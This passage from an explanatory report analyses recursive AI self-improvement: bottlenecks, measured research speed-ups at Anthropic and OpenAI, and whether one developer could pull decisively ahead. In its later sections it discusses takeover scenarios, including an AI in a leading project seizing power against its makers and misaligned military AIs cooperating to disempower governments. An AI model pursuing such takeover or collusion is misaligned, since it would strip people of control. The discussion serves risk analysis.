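Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for acceleration. If the elasticity is above 1, the threshold for r stays at 1. If it is exactly 1, labour counts only for its share of research, so r has to exceed 2 if that share is half. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 and have already reduced their r to allow for it. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

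Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than salaries. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity was about zero, which would rule out a software intelligence explosion.

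The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which would make the ratio nine instead of a third. Such an error wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. That September 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, still describes their findings as inconclusive.

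Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a developer can run more of them on the same chips. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but not if a useful test has to be nearly as large as the best current model, because the developer will also use the better algorithms to train a larger model, and the tests will have to grow with it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which is some evidence that small experiments can be informative. Automated researchers could also plan their tests more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop failing runs early. Work on prompts, or on the tools that surround a model, takes little compute.

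A shortage of compute could also slow progress, because some algorithms are only worthwhile at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress of 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. A developer with a fixed number of chips might discover methods that it lacks the compute to use. But researchers may have concentrated on large-scale methods only because they expected to have more compute every year.

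### Duplicated work and disappearing ideas

Ten people who each work for a month rarely achieve as much as one person working for ten months. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of researchers raises their useful output by only about 50%, though they know of no good evidence for the figure.

The value of r already reflects duplication among past researchers, because it compares their actual effort with the progress they made. The objection therefore matters only if automated researchers duplicate each other's work more than people do. If doubling their number raised output by 32% instead of 50%, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.8. That could easily happen, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Eth and Davidson expect the opposite, because copies can share databases and start from the same research plan. Duplication also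 does less harm when a program can check the results, since only one attempt needs to succeed. According to an Epoch AI report of July 2026, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

Any estimate of r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so that isn't a separate objection. The more serious objection is that r could fall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress. Suppose half the cost of training comes from steps AI can improve without limit, and half from steps it can't improve at all. AI could then at most halve the total cost.

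The time needed to train each new model looks like a smaller problem if developers spend some of their efficiency gains on shorter training runs. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months. Davidson and Houlden's results hardly changed when they added this delay.

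### People as the bottleneck

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but doesn't expect a takeoff. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that so much effort is lost at each step that progress will look more linear than exponential.

One of Lambert's reasons is that AI is best at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text more accurately isn't always more useful, and most of the difficulty late in training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making something else worse. Lambert also thinks that people will run out of instructions to give agents. A researcher can find work for three or four agents, and perhaps for 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. And executives will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, so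 office politics will affect how AI is improved.

These are good reasons to expect *partial* automation to disappoint. If people still do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes 20 times faster and then stops speeding up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share never shrinks, extra efficiency soon stops speeding up research.

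Lambert's arguments apply less to Eth and Davidson's scenario, in which AI can already choose the tasks and weigh the results. He doubts that models will be able to do this soon, and compares them with AutoML, a method of automating model design that caused great excitement around 2017 but changed little. The comparison is weak evidence, because AutoML tools searched through options that people had specified. His point about executives would still apply after full automation, unless they let AI allocate the compute too.

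In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those improvements. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

This argument is persuasive for hospitals and courts, which have to change their procedures before they can make much use of a better model. It is weaker for an AI developer, which can use a new model for research the same day. The gap they see between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones is a bigger obstacle to the self-improvement loop, since choosing a research direction is open-ended. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI might accelerate at checkable work such as programming and mathematics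 well before messier work. Slow adoption would also leave developers with less revenue to spend on chips.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

While people still do part of the research, an r above 1 isn't enough. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for progress to keep accelerating at the present level of automation, even if staff and compute stopped growing. These three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

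- the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of all research inputs
- the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index
- the number of points that models gain when software efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale)

They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Davidson and Houlden's r is a different quantity, which counts only researchers' work and allows for fixed chips. The number of index points is about 6.5, so each extra point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

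The actual gain seems to have been smaller. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, after a rise of 16 points, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely an overestimate. The top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research group METR was a twofold gain, which would be only about 4% per point.

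The threshold is just as uncertain. The same paper includes an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change, and the latest points have probably helped research more than the earlier ones. To narrow these estimates, outsiders would need to know how fast developers' algorithms are improving and how developers divide research spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers.

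## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving about 1.7 times as fast as they would have without help from AI. This figure follows from an outside assessment with wide margins of error, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it. OpenAI has published detailed figures on how many research tasks its agents can finish, but these are harder to convert into a rate of progress.

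### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR's staff. They spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

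METR measured the pace of AI progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can put models on one scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Analysts look for a change of pace by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then comparing the slopes. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

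The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Recent internal models make that hard to believe, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

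Even a real acceleration could have causes other than AI's help. Epoch AI found that its public index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models but by 14 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This change came from a new kind of model and was bigger than the one METR measured. METR's baseline also begins six months before the first reasoning models appeared, so slow early progress may make the recent pace look more unusual than it is.

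METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI is multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has instead risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3, METR's low and high figures, the same calculation gives 1.2 or 2.1.

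Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in the conclusion when it decided which evidence the public would see.

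### What OpenAI's agents can finish

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had much more compute by then, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

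OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, covered how often agents succeed. The estimates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code for running models and serving them to users. The work is also expensive, with some researchers using up to $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

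Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't double a researcher's output. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, while giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes three hours and four minutes, slightly longer than without the agent. At 46%, it takes two hours and 22 minutes, so the researcher completes 27% more tasks than without the agent. At 79%, the researcher completes more than twice as many. Researchers can therefore gain a lot by delegating the tasks that agents do well, but the remaining work will take up more and more of their day.

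The success rates are uncertain. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it left out cases where the outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that analysis needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

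### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps only with code, their total output in a standard economic model grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work.

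Research also needs compute, so Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Researchers who produce 2.8 times as much would then speed up progress by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace, they would have to produce 3.5 times as much. The 1.8 is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's later assessment, which is mildly reassuring because Kwa started from quite different data. But Kwa's model leaves out help with work other than coding, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

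The eightfold figure could be inflated because AI writes longer code for the same job. In an early-2025 METR experiment that randomly allowed or barred AI on each programming task, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the sample was tiny. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, its engineers are producing 4.4 times as much useful code, and research would be moving about 1.5 times as fast as before.

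Some of the extra code is also worth much less than the rest. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on them, so it did not gain four years of research. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes between how much faster technical workers finish their tasks and how much more useful their work is to them and their employer, calling the first speed and the second value in its survey.

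Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are inconclusive. In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams reported a fourfold gain in output, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. They had little experience with the tools, which have improved enormously since, but people may still misjudge the effect. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

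The largest gains so far are in work where a person has already set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these results are weak evidence about the speed of real training runs, since the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

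Claude is less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the separate copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

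Code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff have more ideas for projects than they can pursue. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". These limits help explain how a company can have superhuman help with some tasks and still progress only about twice as fast.

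### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's public statements changed quickly during 2026. In April it said that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

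In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

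The filing is therefore mostly a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's estimate. METR's view of the near future is similar. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Neither the filing nor METR's finding establishes that progress would keep accelerating by itself.

### Do the best internal models give the biggest speed-up?

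We can't tell from Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures whether research has sped up as much at Google, Meta, SpaceX or the Chinese developers. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's September figures don't include a controlled comparison with competitors. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic is gaining more from AI than its rivals are. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A company catching up with the leader would also improve faster than the industry's frontier, even if AI helped every company equally.

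Better evidence comes from Anthropic's code output as its models improved. The table shows the results of applying Kwa's method to that output in three successive quarters, each compared with the years before 2025.

| Quarter | Code per person | Implied output per researcher | Implied pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | × 2.5 | × 1.6 | × 1.3 |
| Early 2026 | × 5.8 | × 2.4 | × 1.6 |
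| Spring 2026 | × 8 | × 2.8 | × 1.8 |

On these figures, a rival whose tools were three months behind Anthropic's in spring 2026 would have done research about 9% more slowly with the same staff and compute, and a rival six months behind about 27% more slowly. The calculation attributes all the growth to better models, although some must have come from people learning to use them, and it takes the line counts at face value. It still suggests that a short delay slows a follower only a little, while a six-month delay slows it considerably.

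Followers have to wait longer if the leaders don't sell their best research tools. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the twenty who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

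The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. The second most common was the shortage of compute. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries, in which case a developer would lose money by renting that compute to customers for much less. Those who expected release mostly said that developers need revenue and have to impress investors. The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on self-improvement, so people who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to take part.

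Outsiders still have little information about how much AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, October 2026) called a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were pursuing self-improving AI "a rare look" at their work. Even when a leading company sells its best model, it keeps a cost advantage, because its own researchers use the model for the cost of the compute while a rival's researchers pay the list price.

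## Could self-improvement let one developer pull far ahead?

Self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a very large capability gap, but only if rivals' research doesn't speed up until they have built equally good AI themselves. If the leader's AI speeds up their research too, the lead shrinks. Even a large gap may be brief, because a rival three months behind will reach the leader's present level in three months unless something stops it.

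### How a time lead becomes a capability gap

If software doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader's software is better by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A three-month lead puts a developer ahead by a factor of 1.4 when doubling takes six months, but by a factor of 8 when doubling takes one month, because the leader doubles three more times while the follower reaches the leader's earlier level.

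A factor of 8 means that the leader can run eight times as many automated researchers on the same chips, or the equivalent, not that its AI is eight times as clever. If the leader used an eightfold advantage to train a bigger model, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law implies that the model's prediction error would be only about 10% lower.

Whether the gap then grows depends on r, the returns to software research. In the table, two developers have equal chips, and the leader automates its research three months before the follower. Each developer's first doubling after automating takes a month.

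| Months since the leader automated | Gap if r = 0.8 | Gap if r = 1 | Gap if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 8 | 55 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 8 | 2,100 |

The follower is three months behind in every cell. At r = 1.2, the equation makes the leader's software infinite after about nine months, and the gap between the two developers' software grows without bound as the leader nears that point. Real software would reach some limit first. The follower would reach the same limit three months later, and the gap would close.

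All this assumes that the follower develops AI in the same way as the leader, has as much compute for research, and learns nothing from the leader. The first assumption is reasonable, because the leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways. Equal compute is just a convenient starting point. The third assumption has been false so far, because followers have made heavy use of published methods.

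The assumption that the leader keeps its AI researchers to itself matters most, because it determines when the follower speeds up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and AI researchers cut the doubling time from six months to one. If the follower has to build its own AI researchers, it speeds up three months after the leader. The time lead stays at three months, but the gap grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 8. If the leader sells its AI researchers from the start, both developers speed up on the same day, so the gap stays at 1.4 and the time lead falls to about two weeks.

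### A follower with more chips

A follower can make up for a late start with more compute. Suppose the leader's software is 8 times better than the follower's and doubles every month, r is 1, and each developer's research speed is proportional to its compute.

| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Position after six months |
|---|---|
| Half | Leader ahead by a factor of 64 |
| Equal | Leader ahead by a factor of 8 |
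| One and a half times | Level |
| Double | Follower ahead by a factor of 8 |

Twice the compute probably wouldn't bring twice the progress. If it brought only 50% more, in line with Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplicated work, a follower with double the leader's compute would take six months to catch up instead of three.

If r is above 1, the follower also has to overcome the leader's growing speed. At r = 1.2, a follower that automates three months late needs about 50% more compute than the leader to catch up before the equation breaks down.

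The developer with the best model may not have the most chips. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model for much of 2026, but OpenAI's planned compute spending of $856 billion is larger than the $630 billion of infrastructure deals in Anthropic's filing. The two sums may cover different periods, and neither measures how much compute will go to research.

### Bostrom's two projects

Bostrom expected a single winner if the takeoff was shorter than the time separating the projects. He also pointed out that two projects can go through a takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability.

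In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and one project has a six-month lead. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader gets there, the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap between them widens once the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

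Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. His conclusion assumes that the leader could disable every rival in the six months before the follower also reaches strong superintelligence. Growth curves can't show whether this is true, because it depends on what a superintelligence could do in the world.

He also gave two reasons why the time lead might grow. A follower that drops too far back may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, much as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. An organisation made up largely of AI would also avoid some problems of big companies, such as bureaucracy and employees who take secrets to a competitor. This second reason depends on the AI systems reliably working towards the developer's goals, and it is weaker while people still work there, because they can leave.

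### Does growth start in one place?

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing in 2008 about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world like this. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), in which one AI would become far smarter than anything else in weeks or even hours.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that the world economy may start doubling every few months or faster some time in the next few centuries. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, he said that the main disagreement was about "how local that rate of change might start". If many teams have software that steadily improves itself, none of them gains much on the others. One team can pull far ahead only if it finds an insight that makes it vastly better at self-improvement.

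Hanson thought such an insight unlikely, because innovation usually consists of a few good ideas and many details. His example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Lenat decided that it didn't know enough. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had since spent 15 years on Cyc, a system designed to hold far more knowledge, and that it hadn't taken off either.

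In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson counts only three occasions in the last few million years when overall growth suddenly became much faster and stayed that way: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. The gains were spread more equally each time, and he attributes all three transitions mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. Hanson himself calls these few cases a weak guide.

Yudkowsky answered in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the rest of the world is less formidable than it looks. He pointed out that most people aren't scientists, and that scientists need years of schooling, work only part of the day and have to explain their ideas to each other in words. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a game of chess against Garry Kasparov, choosing their moves by vote, and lost. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how badly human minds combine, though he later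 learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably. Yudkowsky concluded that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective research power as all of humanity applies to the same problem.

They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson argued that companies in places like Silicon Valley accept some leaks because they benefit from other companies' leaks. A project that cuts itself off loses that benefit, and if it also refuses to sell its inventions, it loses revenue. Yudkowsky thought the richest country hadn't left all the others behind because knowledge crossed borders, whereas an AI's improvements to itself could stay within the project that developed it.

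The industry has developed in a way neither of them described. No small project has taken off by itself, and the leading developers spend billions of dollars on compute, which fits Hanson's view better. But his point about details doesn't mean that progress must be shared. A company with a million automated researchers could make thousands of small improvements and keep them all to itself.

His objection is also weaker against a large company than against the project he had in mind, a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). It is hard to see how such a team could out-innovate the world, but a company that already does a fifth of the world's AI research would have a much smaller gap to close.

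### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could win even if the takeoff were gradual and widely shared. He started from a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that, at several times in the last 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For instance, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If technology moves 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it moves 100 times faster, about four months should be. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects today.

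Kokotajlo then used a simple model to show how a project could keep its lead. Each project can use every public idea plus any it has kept secret. The project with the most secret ideas therefore has the most ideas to work with, so it makes discoveries fastest and adds to its secret ideas fastest. It can pull further ahead of the second-placed project even if it innovates less than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, and he thought investors would support a secretive project for years. He put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more, assuming Christiano was right about the pace.

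In January 2021 he published a correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

When every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its time lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart, where the distance between them increases but the time gap doesn't. He then considered a leader that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. Those public discoveries are like a strong wind behind both cars that provides most of their acceleration. The leader's advantage in ideas then grows slightly, while its time lead shrinks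 dramatically.

Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains ten ideas a month, so the leader is three months ahead. Public research then speeds up, and the follower gains 100 a month. Even if the leader gains 101 a month, after a year it will have only 42 more ideas than the follower, which puts it less than two weeks ahead.

Kokotajlo still believed that a 30-year lead would have been enough since the Industrial Revolution, and that leads of a few months to a few years are common. But he withdrew his argument that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years. If the leading project produces only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He wrote that the corrected argument led to "something close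 to the opposite conclusion".

Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive lead. A reader suggested that power should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might make a better model. But the original argument would still fail, because a leader that depends mostly on public research doesn't get far ahead in ideas either.

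Whether one developer could pull far ahead therefore depends largely on the share of its progress that comes from work its rivals can't use. No developer has published a figure for this share, but it has probably risen. Korinek and Vipra note that most AI developers shared their findings quite freely before ChatGPT and have since become more secretive.

Kokotajlo's claim about funding has only partly held up. Investors have covered enormous losses at OpenAI, but research has become so expensive that secrecy would cost a great deal. If Anthropic had stopped selling its models for the third quarter of 2026, it would have given up $17 billion of revenue.

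### When the leader has better tools

Kokotajlo's two cars are identical, but Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the leading developer progresses faster than its rivals because it does research with better models. In the extreme case, a developer whose model could improve itself without human help would pull ever further ahead and gain a large monopoly.

For fully automated research on equal chips, their condition that progress must not become harder too quickly means that r must be above 1. A developer whose software is 8 times better than its rival's improves it about 40% faster than the rival if r is 1.2, at the same rate if r is 1, and about 40% more slowly if r is 0.8. The loop gives the leader better researchers, but whether the leader also improves faster depends on r, and nobody knows its value well.

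The loop looks fairly weak while people still do much of the work. For spring 2026, Kwa's method suggested that a rival whose tools were three months behind Anthropic's would have done research about 9% more slowly. At that rate, the rival loses about one extra month a year, which it could probably make up with more compute or a few good ideas. The slowdown was about 27% for a rival six months behind, because the code output of Anthropic's engineers grew much faster in early 2026 than in the spring. That rival loses about three extra months a year, which is harder to make up.

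A leader would get the full benefit of self-improvement only if its rivals had no useful AI. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a leading company whose AI makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. Against rivals with no such help, that company would gain an extra six months of ordinary progress every year. In reality, its rivals would have their own AI to help with their research or would buy someone else's.

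Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but she thinks the gap could widen when the self-improvement loop becomes much stronger. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead around the time of "AI research parity", when AI is roughly as good at AI research as people are, would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' AI.

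This argument depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If software doubles every three months, a three-month lead is a factor of 2. If automation doubles the pace of research, the same lead becomes a factor of 4. With the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden chose as their median, software would double about every 11 days, and a three-month lead would become a factor of 256.

There is good evidence that the leaders are close together, and the arithmetic that converts a time lead into a capability gap is sound. But the estimate of an eightfold jump is very uncertain. That the leader would keep its best AI systems for research to itself is also an assumption, although many AI researchers expect companies to do so. One of Cotra's proposed remedies, requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, would let followers speed up at the same time as the leader.

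### One system, one company or one country?

Yudkowsky imagined a single AI system running away, and Kokotajlo's main worry in 2019 was that an AI in the leading project might take over against its makers' wishes. Cotra adds that having closely matched rivals may not prevent this. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, pursuing goals their makers never intended, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. So the number of developers at the frontier matters less if none of them can control its AI.

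A company that does control its AI still has to contend with the rest of the economy. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), Christiano pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. But the leading developers now have much larger budgets. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, and 1,000 times that is $34 trillion, about a third of the $100 trillion that Korinek and Vipra give for the world economy. This comparison is rough, because a company would still need factories, customers and raw materials, so its output wouldn't rise in proportion to its AI's productivity.

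Christiano thought that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize anyone else's. Kokotajlo answered in his 2021 review that he was imagining a company that gained control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, not one at war with the United States. Others in the 2014 discussion mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Critics replied that disease and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of the Spaniards' success. Kokotajlo thought the allies made the comparison better, since an AI could also work through human factions. These arguments make a takeover by a company conceivable, but the Aztecs and Incas had no warning, whereas governments already know who the leading AI companies are and where they are located.

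Christiano found it much more plausible that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. A country already has an army and a legal system, and it can combine the chips and discoveries of several companies. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government merges its best researchers into one group and gives them almost half of the country's AI compute. But China has only about 12% of the world total in that scenario, and its best models remain about six months behind.

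The gap between the United States and China is also wider than the gap between the leading companies. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, while the lead among American developers changed hands several times in 2026. If software began doubling every month and followers learned nothing from leaders, a one-month lead between two American companies would amount to a factor of 2, and a seven-month lead over China to a factor of 128. If China also had only half as much compute for research, its gap with the United States would pass a factor of 1,000 within another six months. On these assumptions, the United States is more likely to pull far ahead of China than any American company is to pull far ahead of the others.

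## How fast do a leader's advances reach its rivals?

Most of what a leading AI developer discovers reaches its rivals within a year, and some of it within weeks. Economists call this spread of models, methods and know-how "diffusion". A rival can use a finished model as soon as it gets one, but needs months to turn a method into a model. The delays in this table are rough guesses based on a handful of cases.

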